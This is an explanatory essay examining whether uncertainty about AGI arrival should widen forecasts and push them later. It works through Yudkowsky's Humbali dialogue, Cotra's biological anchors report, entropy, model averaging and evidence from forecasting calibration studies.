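# Does deep uncertainty about AGI justify a broad distribution over arrival dates?

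## The 2021 dialogue and the argument at issue

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is an AI system that can do virtually any cognitive task a human can. Forecasters disagree, sometimes by decades, about when developers will build one. They also disagree about how to forecast it. Some extrapolate the growth of computing power, some look at how long other technologies took to develop, and some poll researchers. People face deep uncertainty when they do not know, or cannot agree on, the right model or probabilities, and the arrival date of AGI is plausibly a case of this.

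Many people who accept that description spread their probability widely over future dates because they do not know when AGI will come. They take this to mean expecting AGI later than a more confident person would. In December 2021 Eliezer Yudkowsky, founder of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute and an early writer on the dangers of AGI, attacked that inference in a fictional dialogue. An invented character named Chris Humbali makes the inference and loses the argument.

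### How to read a timeline distribution

A timeline distribution is a person's probabilities for AGI arriving in each future year. The probabilities need not add up to 100% by any particular date, because AGI might come very late or never. The median is the date by which the person thinks AGI has a 50% chance of having arrived. The 80% interval runs from the date by which they give AGI a 10% chance of having arrived to the date by which they give it a 90% chance. A distribution is broad if its 80% interval spans decades.

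Suppose Ines and Oskar each forecast at the start of 2027 when AGI will arrive, using five-year periods. Ines puts 25% on 2027–2031, 50% on 2032–2036 and 25% on 2037–2041. Oskar puts 12.5% on each of the eight periods from 2027 to 2066. Both spread the probability evenly within each period.

| | Ines | Oskar |
|---|---|---|
| Median | middle of 2034 | end of 2046 |
| 80% interval | end of 2028 to end of 2039 (11 years) | end of 2030 to end of 2062 (32 years) |
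| Entropy, by five-year period | 1.5 bits | 3 bits |

Entropy, in the last row, measures how spread out a distribution is. It is the sum of each period's probability times its base-2 logarithm, with the sign reversed (H = −Σ p log₂ p). For Ines, this is 0.25 × 2 + 0.5 × 1 + 0.25 × 2 = 1.5. Entropy is also the average number of yes-or-no questions Ines or Oskar would need to learn the true period from someone who knew it, if they chose their questions efficiently. Ines would first ask whether the answer is 2032–2036. Half the time it would be, and otherwise she would need one more question. Oskar would always need three.

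The figure also depends on how a forecaster divides time. With single years instead of five-year periods, both entropies rise by about 2.3 bits, to 3.8 and 5.3. Oskar's is still 1.5 bits higher, but only because the periods are still equal in length. The AI safety researcher who writes as davidad makes the general point that a distribution's entropy is undefined without a base measure, which is a weighting of the possible dates. Counting every year equally is one such choice, and people usually make it without noticing.

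### Cotra's report and Yudkowsky's reply

The forecast behind the dispute came from Ajeya Cotra, a researcher at Open Philanthropy, a large foundation that funds work on AI safety. Her *Draft report on AI timelines* (Cotra 2020) estimated when "transformative AI", meaning AI that would change the world about as much as the Industrial Revolution did, would become affordable. Transformative AI is not defined the same way as AGI, though the blogger Scott Alexander, reviewing the dispute in Astral Codex Ten's *Biological Anchors*, supposes that such a system would probably have to be about as smart as a human. Cotra's main estimates were a 10% chance by 2031, 50% by 2052 and almost 80% by 2100.

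Cotra estimated how much computation it would take to train a neural network to match a human brain, how quickly better algorithms and cheaper hardware would bring the cost down, and how much money somebody would eventually spend. Transformative AI would become affordable in the year when the falling cost met the rising budget. Because she had no single figure for the training computation, she used six biological "anchors", ranging from about 10²⁴ operations (what a brain performs in a childhood) to about 10⁴¹ (what all animal nervous systems performed over evolutionary history). She gave each anchor a weight. According to Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks trends in AI, she reserved the last 10% for the possibility that all six were far too low.

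The resulting distribution is very broad. Less than 80% of the probability falls before 2100, so the cumulative probability doesn't reach 90% until after the end of the century, and the 80% interval is at least seventy years long. The distribution is this broad because Cotra was unsure of particular inputs, one of them by seventeen orders of magnitude, not because she appealed to a principle about ignorance. In the post announcing the draft, she called the quantitative estimates "very much in flux".

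*Biology-Inspired AGI Timelines* (Yudkowsky, 2021) replied to Cotra with a dialogue of about 20,000 words. It opens in 1988 with the roboticist Hans Moravec, who compares the brain with future supercomputers and predicts strong AI in about 2010. Later, a character named OpenPhil defends Cotra's report. A character named Eliezer, who speaks for the author, objects to both that machines will use computation differently from brains, so the amount the brain uses is no guide to the date. OpenPhil replies that the report gave a wide range. Eliezer answers that a bad estimate does not become a good one by being the midpoint of a wide distribution, and that the right response to so much possible error is to discard the model.

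### Humbali's argument

Humbali first appears in the 1988 scene. He introduces himself as the cousin of a character from an earlier Yudkowsky dialogue and as the "standard-bearer for good calibration, intellectual humility, the outside view". He interrupts when Eliezer confidently says that engineers could build a mind as capable as a human one with less computing power than a brain uses. He asks how anyone who thinks the future is so hard to predict can be confident of that. Here and later, his usual objection is "what if you're wrong?"

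He returns at the end, after the debate with OpenPhil, with a stronger version of the argument. He now says that the possibility that Eliezer is wrong should, by itself, move Eliezer's forecast toward OpenPhil's. This requires him to show that Eliezer expects AGI sooner than OpenPhil does. Eliezer dislikes naming years and gives none, but he concedes that his behaviour seems to reveal a median well before 2050, which the characters use as a round figure for Cotra's median.

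Humbali then argues that a forecaster who expects AGI early has a lower-entropy distribution, because it puts more probability on each year in which AGI might arrive. From 2021, a median of 2050 spreads 50% over 29 years, or about 1.7% a year, while a median of, say, 2035 spreads the same 50% over 14 years, or about 3.6% a year. Humbali concludes that, to the extent that Eliezer is wrong, his distribution should shift "in the direction of maximum entropy", which Humbali takes to mean toward OpenPhil's distribution, and therefore later.

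Humbali's comparison of entropies is fair enough. Even davidad, who thinks that Humbali is confused, grants that Humbali's distribution has more entropy than Eliezer's if every year counts equally. But measuring spread doesn't determine which distribution a person should move to after discovering a possible mistake, and Humbali offers no argument for a rule that does.

At this point Yudkowsky stops the dialogue and asks whether Humbali is right that generic uncertainty about being wrong, without extra premises, should increase the entropy of one's distribution over AGI arrival dates, "thereby moving out its median further away in time". He asks readers to work out an answer before they read on, and warns that he might have deliberately given Humbali the better argument.

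Eliezer's own reply uses the example of an absurdly distant forecast, with a median 50,000 years away, which has enormous entropy and yet implies near-certainty that AGI will not come in the next thousand years. Humbali has already described his own view, AGI sometime in the next century with a median about thirty years out, as the right amount of confidence for a reasonable person. He now has to admit that the 50,000-year forecast is overconfident, and he makes a stronger claim for his own view, saying that a person who holds it is "about as uncertain as anybody could possibly be". He argues that anyone who spreads the probability out further is declaring that AGI probably won't arrive within thirty years, that anyone who pulls it in is declaring that it probably will, and that either would be overconfident.

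That reasoning doesn't favor thirty years over any other median. A median of thirty years leaves a person maximally uncertain about whether AGI will arrive within thirty years, but the same argument would support a median of ten years or a hundred just as well. The flaw is easy to miss because thirty years sounds moderate. Earlier in the dialogue, Yudkowsky has Eliezer cite Charles Platt's quip that every forecast puts strong AI thirty years from the date of the forecast. In 2021, thirty years out was also almost exactly Cotra's median.

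Humbali then treats this as a fallback distribution, the one a forecaster should use if their own model is wrong. He says everyone should revert to it in proportion to their self-doubt. Eliezer points out that he already allows for error in both directions around his median. Humbali replies that this does not count, because Eliezer is still certain of the distribution as a whole. He is right that being unsure of the date is different from being unsure of the method that produced one's probabilities. But when pressed about why his distribution deserves to be the fallback, he tells Eliezer to defer to other people's forecasts, which is a different argument.

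### The straw-man complaint

Yudkowsky did not attribute Humbali's argument to Open Philanthropy. In the closing lines, the OpenPhil character asks whether Eliezer thinks the organisation argues like Humbali. "Good heavens, no!" he answers, and says that this is why Humbali is a separate character. A meeting with one effective altruist (a member of a movement that tries to do the most good with limited resources) prompted the exchange. This person was puzzled and even offended that Yudkowsky did not move toward Open Philanthropy's estimates to whatever extent he was unsure of his own. In the comments under the dialogue, Yudkowsky wrote that this person had inspired the piece more than his recent written debates with Cotra and others had.

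Several readers still thought the character of Humbali was unfair. Kaj Sotala wrote that the post got much of its rhetorical force from an "intentionally stupid character" and used him to slip in a conclusion that would look much weaker without the device. Matthew Barnett enjoyed the writing but felt that Yudkowsky was attacking a straw man who partly agreed with Barnett. Aryeh Englander reported that when an author accuses careful people of elementary blunders, a reader starts to suspect the author of misdescribing them, though he did not endorse this reaction as an argument. Yudkowsky had anticipated the complaint. In the 1988 scene, a "modern person" interrupts to ask whether anybody would really argue as Humbali does, and both Moravec and Eliezer shout that people would.

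The complaint is right about some of what Humbali says. At one point he explains that the proper people to defer to are himself and the friends whose peer pressure he feels, which needs no refutation. The complaint is weaker against his central idea, because serious forecasters do something similar. Later that month Holden Karnofsky, then head of Open Philanthropy, replied to the dialogue in *Reply to Eliezer on Biological Anchors* (2021). He wrote that he and Cotra both tend to adjust forecasts in a conservative direction for generic "burden of proof" reasons, and that most of his case against shorter timelines came down to a lack of strong arguments for them plus that burden. He did not mention entropy, and a burden of proof concerns who must supply an argument, not how to measure spread, but he also reasoned from a shortage of good evidence to a later date.

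Karnofsky disagreed with Humbali, however, on the point Humbali cares about most. He guessed that much of the dialogue was a reaction to "Humbali" types and said he had some sympathy with it. He wrote that Cotra's report offers no affirmative argument for changing the mind of someone who expects AGI soon for reasons unrelated to biology. He also knew several people whose medians were fifteen years or less after reading the report.

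### Two questions inside one

Without the character, the inference has four steps:

1. My model of when AGI will arrive may be wrong.
2. To the extent that it is wrong, I should move toward the probabilities of someone who has no model.
3. Those probabilities are more spread out than mine.
4. Spreading mine out moves my median later.

Hardly anyone disputes step 1. Steps 2 and 3 concern whether someone who does not know when AGI will come should, for that reason alone, hold a wide distribution over arrival dates. Step 4 concerns whether a wide distribution means expecting AGI later. The word "thereby" in Yudkowsky's question to his readers makes it easy to miss that these are separate questions.

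Ines can show that they are separate. Suppose she decides that she knows less than she thought about what happens if AGI does not come soon. She keeps her forecast up to mid-2034, which gives even odds of AGI by then, and spreads the other half of her probability evenly over the years to 2100. Her 80% interval grows from 11 years to almost 60, but her median stays the same. Or suppose she moves her original forecast twenty years later without changing its shape. Her median is now 2054, eight years after Oskar's, but her entropy is still 1.5 bits, half of his.

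## The case that doubt should pull a forecast toward ignorance

A serious defender of Humbali would begin by splitting step 2 of the inference, because it runs two claims together. One is that forecasters should allow for the possibility that their model is wrong. The other is that, if it is wrong, they should believe what a person with no model would believe, which Humbali takes to be the most spread-out distribution available. Separating the two gives this argument:

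1. My model of when AGI will arrive has some chance of being badly wrong.
2. My forecast should combine the model's distribution with the one I would hold if I knew the model was wrong, each weighted by its probability.
3. If I knew the model was wrong, I should hold the most spread-out distribution.
4. The most spread-out distribution has a later median than my model does.
5. So my forecast should have a later median than my model does.

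The conclusion follows from the premises, because the median of a weighted average of two distributions always lies between their two medians. Premises 1 and 2 are hard to reject, and premise 4 depends on which distribution counts as the most spread-out. The argument therefore rests mainly on premise 3.

There is a decent reason to believe this. Ines puts 50% on 2032–2036, so she thinks something favours those five years over others. If her only reason for thinking so was a model that has failed, she should stop favouring them. Applying the same reasoning to every period leaves no date more likely than any other. Humbali seems to have this in mind when he says that other people's ways of thinking about the problem impose "extra assumptions" and that his is what remains without them.

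But a forecaster whose model fails still has other evidence. Suppose Ines based her forecast on the growth of computing power, and then learned that computing power has little to do with when AGI arrives. She would still know roughly how many people work on AI, how much companies spend on it and what current systems can do, all of which bears on the date. Humbali, in Yudkowsky's dialogue, uses what he knows on other subjects. He admits that he doesn't forecast the next minute of his own vision as random static, although that would be the maximum-entropy forecast. He doesn't say why he would treat AGI differently. Which distribution is most spread out also depends on the choice of base measure.

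### Mixing in a fallback

The argument improves if the defender drops entropy and keeps the weighted average. The forecaster decides how likely the model is to be wrong, works out a fallback distribution for that case, and reports the mixture of the two:

P(AGI by year t) = (1 − w) × M(t) + w × F(t)

Here w is the chance that the model is wrong, M(t) is the model's probability of AGI by year t, and F(t) is the fallback's. The formula does not require F to be as spread out as possible.

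*Probing the Improbable* (Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg, 2008) made the case for this formula in a different setting, the risk of catastrophes such as a particle accelerator destroying the Earth. Suppose a report puts the chance of a catastrophe at one in a billion. Strictly, that is the chance if the report's argument is sound. Now suppose there is a one in a thousand chance that the argument contains a serious flaw, and a one in a thousand chance of catastrophe if it does. The overall probability is then just over one in a million, a thousand times the report's figure, and nearly all of it comes from the possibility of a flaw. Writing the report more carefully can't fix this, because no argument can fully account for its own possible failure, so a second argument is needed to assess the first.

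The size of w is a matter of judgment, but Ord and colleagues suggest some ways to think about it. One is to look at how often journals retract papers. They cite an estimate that between 0.1% and 1% of biomedical papers would be retracted if every journal's papers were scrutinized as closely as those in the top journals. They treat this as a lower bound on the rate of serious error, since many flawed papers are never retracted. A forecast of an unprecedented technology surely deserves more doubt than a typical biomedical paper. Another way is to ask separately how likely it is that the background theory is adequate, that the model built on it is adequate, and that the calculations are correct. A forecaster who answers 80%, 70% and 95% has only a 53% chance of being right about all three, even though none of the answers sounds especially doubtful.

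Moravec's forecast shows why the separation matters. In the dialogue, he allows that one of his figures may be off by a factor of ten, but says that even two such errors in the same direction would move his date by only about seven years. His forecast of supercomputer speed proved nearly perfect, and Yudkowsky notes that the machines Moravec expected by 2010 came in 2008. But his theory that strong AI would follow once the hardware existed was wrong, and his seven-year margin did not account for that possibility.

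### Why statisticians do this routinely

Bayesian model averaging is a standard statistical version of the procedure. The analyst averages the predictions of several models instead of picking the best one and proceeding as if it were true. In the 1999 tutorial *Bayesian model averaging*, Hoeting, Madigan and colleagues complained that ordinary statistical practice ignores the uncertainty in choosing a model, which leads to "over-confident inferences and decisions that are more risky than one thinks they are".

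Each model's weight is proportional to its prior probability times the probability it gave the observed data. If two models start out equally plausible and one gave the data three times the probability the other did, their weights become 75% and 25%. The method is in everyday use. *ELISA* (2026), which describes software for analysing X-ray and gamma-ray spectra, gives these formulas for cases where the data don't clearly favour one model. *On the Development of Probabilistic Projections of Country-level Progress to the UN* (2025) applies them to countries' progress toward a UN education target and cites earlier work in which averaged predictions scored better than those of any single model.

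Averaging widens a forecast for a reason unrelated to entropy. The variance of a mixture, a measure of its spread, is the average variance of its component distributions plus an amount that grows with the distance between their means. Suppose a model has a standard deviation of five years, and the fallback has the same standard deviation but is centred fifteen years earlier or later. With a 20% chance that the model is wrong, the mixture's standard deviation is 7.8 years. A forecaster who reports the model alone would give five years, because that leaves out the variance due to the distance between the means.

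Cotra's weighted average of six anchors is a mixture of this general kind, but she chose the weights by judgment. Anyone forecasting AGI has to do something similar. Economists can test an inflation model against a new figure every month, but AGI arrives for the first time only once, so forecasters can't use a series of arrivals to sort good models from bad. The possibility that all of a forecaster's models are wrong is even harder to weight, because it makes no predictions to compare with data.

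Even with plentiful data, averaging over models can produce too narrow a distribution. *Model Averaging and its Use in Economics* (2017) stresses that the set of models has to reflect all the uncertainty in the problem. *When are Bayesian model probabilities overconfident?* (2020) documents cases in macroeconomics and neuroscience where one model got nearly all the weight, although other measures of fit showed no large differences between the candidates.

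### How narrow people's forecasts are

Premise 1 matters because people mostly don't allow for their own errors. In the usual experiment, a researcher asks people for ranges that they are 90% sure contain some quantity, such as the weight of a Boeing 787. As few as 50% of the ranges may contain the true value.

Soll, Palley and colleagues (2023), in *Overconfidence in Probability Distributions*, looked for the reason. They asked 594 people recruited online about randomly chosen cities, for instance how long a randomly picked full-time worker in Philadelphia takes to commute. Participants moved sliders to show how likely each range of answers was, and earned more for accuracy. A good answer has to account for both the variation in commutes from person to person and the participant's uncertainty about how commutes are distributed in Philadelphia.

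The researchers scored how concentrated each answer was, from 0 (every range equally likely) to 1 (all the probability on one range). Participants averaged 0.44 and the real distributions averaged 0.40, so people had a fair idea of how much commutes, incomes and house prices vary. But participants had often put the distribution in the wrong place, and their accuracy justified a concentration of only 0.24. For the ranges they thought most likely, their confidence was about 10 percentage points higher than their accuracy.

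The most informative result came from giving about half the participants the true median. Their answers were more accurate but no more concentrated than those of the participants who had to guess it, so the people who knew less did not spread their probability more widely. Soll and colleagues conclude that people are aware of their ignorance but do not know how to build it into a distribution. Mixing a fallback into the forecast is one way to do that.

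Experts make the same mistake, at least when they look far enough ahead. The Federal Reserve Bank of Philadelphia asks professional economic forecasters every quarter to assign probabilities to ranges of growth and inflation. *Study Results from University of California Berkeley Update Understanding of Psychology* (Psychology & Psychiatry Journal, 2024) reports that Berkeley researchers found these forecasters were 53% confident on average and right 23% of the time. The researchers found little sign that the forecasters leaned toward optimism.

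Marco Del Negro, an economist at the New York Fed, gives a more mixed picture of the same survey in Liberty Street Economics' *Are Professional Forecasters Overconfident?* (2024). He and his co-authors took forecasts from 1982 to 2022 and divided each squared error by the variance the forecaster had stated. This ratio would average one if the forecasters were well calibrated. For forecasts between one and two years ahead it averaged between two and four, so the distributions should have been roughly 1.4 to 2 times as wide. For forecasts less than a year ahead it averaged below one, so the forecasters were, if anything, too cautious. The estimates are imprecise, and for inflation they are compatible with good calibration at every horizon.

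AGI forecasts usually look much further ahead than two years, and AGI forecasters get far less practice than economists do, so it would be surprising if they were better at this. Still, these results are about people whose intervals start out too narrow. They give Ines good reason to widen her 11-year interval, but they are much less relevant to Cotra, whose interval is already at least seventy years long.

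### Evidence about one's own reliability

Philosophers use the term "higher-order evidence" for information about how well someone reasons, as opposed to information about the subject of their reasoning. In a standard example, a doctor reads a patient's test results, settles on a diagnosis and chooses a drug. A nurse then points out that the doctor has been awake for thirty-six hours, and that doctors in that state often make mistakes without noticing. The test results haven't changed, and the doctor goes over the reasoning again and finds it just as convincing. Even so, it seems clear that the doctor should become less confident and have a colleague check the diagnosis before giving the drug.

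If that is right, a forecaster who learns that similar forecasters are usually overconfident has a reason to lower their confidence, even if they find no flaw in their own model. The nurse's remark gives the doctor the same kind of reason.

The main objection is that lack of sleep is a fact about the doctor, not the patient. Suppose the original reasoning was flawless. Then the test results support the diagnosis exactly as strongly as they did before the nurse spoke, and a doctor who becomes less sure holds a belief that the medical evidence doesn't support. The usual reply is that tired doctors can't tell their flawless nights from their bad ones, so those who discount their judgment when tired will do better overall. An objector can accept that this is the better policy and still deny that it makes lower confidence the correct response to the test results.

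For forecasting, though, the policy is what counts, since calibration is a matter of how a way of forecasting performs over many cases.

The nurse gives the doctor a specific fact that bears on how often the doctor is wrong, while Humbali only asks Eliezer "what if you're wrong?" Eliezer complains that this question will sound just as forceful after he revises his view. If it were a reason to move once, it would be a reason to move again, and so on without end. Thirty-six hours without sleep is a reason to adjust once, by an amount that depends on how much worse tired doctors do.

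Eliezer does adjust for evidence of this kind. He tells Humbali that he pushes his AGI dates "a little further out" because he has noticed that events take longer than he guesses. His past guesses were mostly too early, which justifies both the adjustment and its direction.

### Choosing the fallback

Most forecasters don't have such a record for AGI, so the repaired argument is incomplete for them. The formula needs F, the distribution to hold if the model is wrong, and neither averaging nor evidence of overconfidence supplies it. The doctor can get F from a rested colleague, or from how common each disease is among patients with the same symptoms. Somebody who knows nothing about commuting in Philadelphia can start from commuting in other American cities, but AGI has no obvious equivalent.

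In the catastrophe example the choice of fallback hardly mattered, because almost any fallback gives a higher probability than one in a billion. Ord and colleagues concede that this holds only for extreme estimates, and that the extra doubt could just as well lower an ordinary probability. Ines gives AGI a 50% chance of arriving by mid-2034, which is not extreme. Mixing in her fallback makes her forecast earlier if the fallback gives AGI more than a 50% chance by then, and later if it gives less.

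Humbali proposes OpenPhil's distribution as F. But F is what a forecaster would believe after learning that their own model was wrong, and that needn't resemble their opponent's view. Suppose Eliezer gives 70% to his own model, 1% to Cotra's and 29% to possibilities that nobody has worked out. If he learns only that his own model is wrong, the other two keep their proportions, and Cotra's share rises to about 3%. He rejects Cotra's model because he thinks machines will use computation differently from brains, and that objection doesn't depend on his own timing being right. The other 97% goes to possibilities that nobody has worked out, and the repaired argument leads to a later date only if most of that probability belongs on late dates. Being unsure which model is right doesn't establish that. A defender would need further evidence, such as how long comparable technologies have taken, or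 perhaps other people's forecasts.

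## The case that doubt has no built-in direction

Humbali would put the unassigned probability on late dates, because he thinks a more spread-out forecast is humbler. Yudkowsky replies that this rule leads to absurd results, and that doubt about a model doesn't by itself favour late dates over early ones.

### The 50,000-year forecast

Human beings have existed for at least 50,000 years without building AGI. Somebody who knew nothing else might guess that it will take about another 50,000 years, which is one way to arrive at the median forecast in Eliezer's reply. Humbali at first calls that forecast a little too unconfident even for him, since people know something about how AGI might come about.

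He also calls it overconfident once Eliezer points out that it gives about a 99% chance that AGI won't arrive in the next 1,000 years. Only half the probability falls before the median, which is 50,000 years away, and 1,000 years is a fiftieth of that time.

Both of his reactions are natural, because the forecast is vague about the year AGI will arrive but nearly certain that nobody now alive will see it. Suppose the forecaster spreads the probability evenly over 100,000 years. The forecast's entropy over single years is 16.6 bits, compared with 5.3 for Oskar's, but this measures only the vagueness about the year. On the yes-or-no question of whether AGI arrives within 1,000 years, the entropy is 0.08 bits out of a possible 1.

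A rule of moving toward higher entropy also has no stopping point. It would take Oskar from forty years to 10,000, and one of Yudkowsky's readers observed that an even spread over 10,000 years is a ludicrously confident prediction, since it gives AGI a 1% chance of arriving in the next century. Humbali wants to stop at a median of about thirty years, but the rule provides no reason to stop there.

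Thirty years may still have been a sensible forecast, given what people knew in 2021. But Humbali would have to defend it with that knowledge, and he had claimed that his argument worked "without adding any other assumptions".

### Which way a mistake points

Eliezer objects more generally to the question "what if you're wrong?" because it is easy to worry about being wrong and much harder to see in which direction. The history of technology supports him. He recalls that two years before the first aeroplane flight in 1903, and two years before the first nuclear weapons in 1945, people said the invention was fifty years off. Others had predicted that the same inventions would arrive decades earlier than they did.

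The possibilities Humbali raises would mostly delay AGI. For example, he suggests that a computer might have to simulate the brain neurotransmitter by neurotransmitter, which would take far more computing power than Moravec allowed for. But somebody who doesn't know how AGI will work also doesn't know what obstacles remain. Another reader noted that, for all such a person knows, Google already has enough computing power for AGI, or AGI could run on ordinary consumer hardware. They can't even rule out that a researcher will have the final insight in the next twenty minutes.

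Eliezer's argument violates the same principle for much of the dialogue. He maintains both that Cotra's estimate is useless as a guide to the date and that it is predictably too late. The OpenPhil character objects that he has to choose. If the method Cotra describes would work, her date is a rough upper limit, since a better method may bring AGI sooner. If it wouldn't work, AGI may need more computation than she allowed for and arrive later. Eliezer grants that "there's some justice to that" and separates the two claims. He holds that the biological estimate provides very little information about the date, and that AGI will arrive earlier than Cotra estimates. He bases the earlier date on his own model, not on his reasons for rejecting hers.

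Eliezer has noticed that events run slower than he guesses, so he moves his dates a little later to correct for that bias. He isn't moving them toward 2050 in particular, and the size of the correction doesn't depend on what Open Philanthropy thinks.

Eliezer also denies that people with wide distributions are entitled to criticise people with narrow ones. A distribution describes what one person knows, so "somebody else is allowed to be less ignorant". Oskar's 32-year interval describes Oskar's knowledge, and Ines may know something that he doesn't. Eliezer thinks people should look for a model that makes narrow predictions, and settle for a wide distribution if they can't find one. He admits that some will narrow their forecasts around the wrong dates, and says they find out when they observe something their model ruled out.

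With AGI that observation might come very late. Eliezer therefore asks anybody who claims to have good information about timing to make bold predictions about nearer years as well. OpenPhil answers that its forecast was wide and that it never claimed to predict the timing precisely. It asks why Eliezer, who presumably has a median too, doesn't have to make the same predictions. He replies that he has only intuitions, and that a wise forecaster doesn't expect these to be very good. This candid reply weakens his position, because even if Humbali can't fault him merely for being narrow, Eliezer can't show that he knows more than Cotra does.

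### Doubt that a forecast already includes

When Yudkowsky asked his readers whether Humbali was right, several answered that nothing should change. A probability distribution already expresses uncertainty. If Ines made her forecast properly, it includes the chance that her model is wrong, so reminding her of that chance gives her no new evidence.

Suppose her model gives AGI a 57.5% chance by mid-2034. She thinks there is a 20% chance that the model is wrong, and if it is, she would put the chance of AGI by then at 20%. Her forecast is the mixture:

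0.8 × 57.5% + 0.2 × 20% = 50%

Now Humbali asks what happens if she is wrong. If she responds by mixing in the fallback again, she gets 0.8 × 50% + 0.2 × 20% = 44%. If he asks once more and she does the same, she gets 39.2%. Each repetition brings her closer to the fallback's 20%, until she has abandoned her model, although she never thought it more than 20% likely to be wrong and has learned nothing new.

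The answer is right for a forecaster who has done the first calculation. But if Ines had only announced the model's 57.5%, Humbali's question would reveal a real omission, and she should move to 50%, or to 62% if her fallback were 80%.

An experiment by Soll and colleagues found that real forecasters often resemble the Ines who left the doubt out. Anyone who says the doubt is already included should be able to show where. Cotra could do so for at least one kind of error, since she reserved a tenth of her probability for the case where all six anchors were too low. Yudkowsky can't easily do so because he avoids putting numbers on his intuitions, which may include plenty of doubt about his whole approach or hardly any.

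The answer has another weakness. It assumes that only new evidence should change a forecast, which holds for a reasoner who has considered every possibility, but people haven't. The essay *good if make prior after data instead of before* accepts that, in theory, revising a prior after seeing the data counts the data twice. But it argues that refusing to revise often ends badly in real problems, because there are endlessly many ways for a claim to be true, and people often can't tell which of them matter until they have seen the data. By the same reasoning, Ines should change her forecast if she realises that she never considered a shortage of electricity or a laboratory keeping a breakthrough secret, even though nothing in the world has changed.

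Asking "What if you're wrong?" can therefore be useful. Eliezer accepts it as a routine check or as something to say to people who have never considered that they might be mistaken.

### What losing confidence returns a forecaster to

Ines may also learn that her model is flawed, for example that one of its steps is wrong. Her forecast should then change, and several readers agreed that it should move back toward her prior, the probabilities she held before she relied on the model. They also agreed that a prior needn't be the most spread-out distribution available. One reader imagined a world in which everybody assumed AGI was five years away. A person there who lost faith in an argument for later dates would shift their forecast earlier.

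That describes the situation today better than it did in 2021. Scott Alexander writes in *What Happened With Bio Anchors?* (2026) that a forecast centred on the 2050s "no longer seems plausible", and that current views mostly range from the late 2020s to the 2040s. Someone who took their prior from the surrounding discussion, as Humbali recommends, would now have an earlier prior than the one Humbali defended.

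One commenter defended a modest version of Humbali's proposal, arguing that someone with no idea how AGI might come about would do well to adopt Cotra's distribution for Open Philanthropy as a prior. That is reasonable advice for a person who has nothing else to go on, but the reason to adopt the distribution is the research behind it. Making it wider would not in itself make it better.

Another reader who answered Yudkowsky's question argued specifically for a simplicity prior, which gives more probability to hypotheses that are simpler to state, because a maximum-entropy prior can make learning impossible. For example, ten flips of a coin about which nothing is known have 1,024 possible sequences, and the maximum-entropy prior over them gives each the same probability. After nine heads in a row, the two remaining sequences, one ending in heads and the other in tails, are still equally likely,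 so the observer has learned nothing about the tenth flip.

Suppose a prior gives 1% to the simple hypothesis that the coin always lands heads and divides the other 99% equally among the possible sequences of flips. After nine heads, the simple hypothesis has a probability of about 84%, and the chance of a tenth head is about 92%. Someone who started from this simplicity prior and returned to it after a mistake could learn from the next nine flips too.

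A simplicity prior has less clear implications for AGI. The reader thought that falling back on it means looking for a few deep regularities in the world, and certainly doesn't mean moving the median to the year 52,021. But the steady growth of computing power is a very simple regularity, and Moravec derived an arrival date of 2010 from it. Someone else might choose the regularity that ambitious projects take longer than planned. Preferring simple hypotheses may rule out some strange forecasts, such as the one based on 50,000 years of waiting, but it doesn't settle which of these regularities applies.

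### Three kinds of error

The same long answer examined how a forecast could have gone wrong. A forecaster who follows Bayes' rule multiplies the prior probability of each hypothesis by the probability of the evidence if that hypothesis were true. The forecaster can misread the evidence, get one of these probabilities wrong, or leave out the true hypothesis, and each mistake has its own correction.

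Someone who has misread evidence should undo whatever change the evidence caused. This often widens the forecast, but it can also narrow it. The commenter's example is a person who thinks they have seen an object defy gravity. They become much less sure how things fall, but once they discover their mistake, they are again confident that a dropped phone will hit the floor. Suppose Ines reads that the leading approach to AI has stalled, and adopts Oskar's forecast. If the report turns out to be false, she should return to her original forecast, which cuts its entropy from 3 bits to 1.5 and makes her median arrival date twelve years earlier.

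Errors in the probabilities should have no predictable direction, at least for a careful person. If Ines knew that she was always too impressed by demonstrations of new systems, she could discount every demonstration, and no known bias would remain. What she shouldn't do is treat all her evidence as uninformative in order to be modest. That just returns her to her prior, and it can lie on either side of her forecast:

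| Chance of AGI by mid-2034 | Before the evidence | After the evidence | After discarding the evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Evidence six times as likely if AGI is near | 20% | 60% | 20% |
| Evidence six times as likely if AGI is far off | 80% | 40% | 80% |

The forecaster in the top row ends up expecting AGI later, and the one in the bottom row sooner. Humbali would instead have both of them even out the probabilities of the hypotheses themselves. This leads toward maximum entropy, and toward the position of the observer who learns nothing from nine heads.

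The commenter thought that nearly all real mistakes consist of leaving out the true hypothesis, because nobody can list every possibility. Moravec's estimate is an example. The OpenPhil character finds it incredible that he counted only the computing power needed to run a brain and ignored the far larger amount needed to train one. Eliezer explains that this was hard to see in 1988, when programmers wrote a chess program and ran it, neural networks with more than a few layers didn't work, and few people imagined a huge, separate training phase.

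A forecaster who takes this seriously will widen the forecast mainly because surprises of this size happen, rather than out of modesty. The interval should be wide enough to contain them. Past surprises also give some idea of how wide to make it, which Humbali's rule doesn't. Moravec couldn't have named the method that would replace his, but he could have asked how often AI methods had changed and how much each change had altered the computing power needed.

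The commenter added that people can often predict something about the hypotheses they have missed. The human brain runs on about 20 watts, but nobody expects AGI to arrive when computers use 20 watts, because brains and computers use energy so differently. Like Eliezer, the commenter thought they also use computation very differently, and took this as a reason to expect AGI before 2051.

Here doubt does have a direction, but it comes from a belief about how AI will develop, and another person could believe the opposite. Moravec's date was too early because the method he missed needed vastly more computation than he had allowed for. Eliezer expects the next change of method to need less computation, so a forecast that misses it would be too late.

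### Forecasters who allow for error in opposite directions

In *My AI Opinions* (2026), Alexander defines AGI as AI intelligent enough to do 90% of knowledge-work jobs, and gives it a 25% chance of arriving by 2027, 50% by 2034 and 75% by 2045. He attributes part of the remaining 25% to a residual worry that he is "fundamentally wrong about everything". He also wants to leave room for the views of people who expect much slower progress.

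Tsvi argues in *Do confident short timelines make sense?* that AGI is not extremely likely to come within ten years. His earlier post, *Views on when AGI comes and on strategy to reduce existential risk*, put the chance at 3–10% for roughly the next ten to fifteen years and 40–45% for the forty-five or so after that. He noted that the first figure would be even lower had he not raised it to account for model uncertainty.

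Alexander and Tsvi both allow for doubt by giving some probability to dates their own models make unlikely, which are late dates for Alexander and early ones for Tsvi. A Humbali who told both men to move their estimates later would be asking Tsvi to take probability away from the years he thinks he is most likely to be underestimating.

A forecaster's record can settle whether their forecasts should move earlier or later, which doubt alone can't. Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, compared forecasts of AI capabilities with what happened over the following eighteen months. Superforecasters, people with an outstanding record on geopolitical questions, and the general public both expected much slower progress than occurred. AI experts also expected slower progress, but their forecasts were closer. Only the leaders of AI companies were mostly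 too optimistic, and only slightly, since what they predicted within six months tended to take six to eighteen months.

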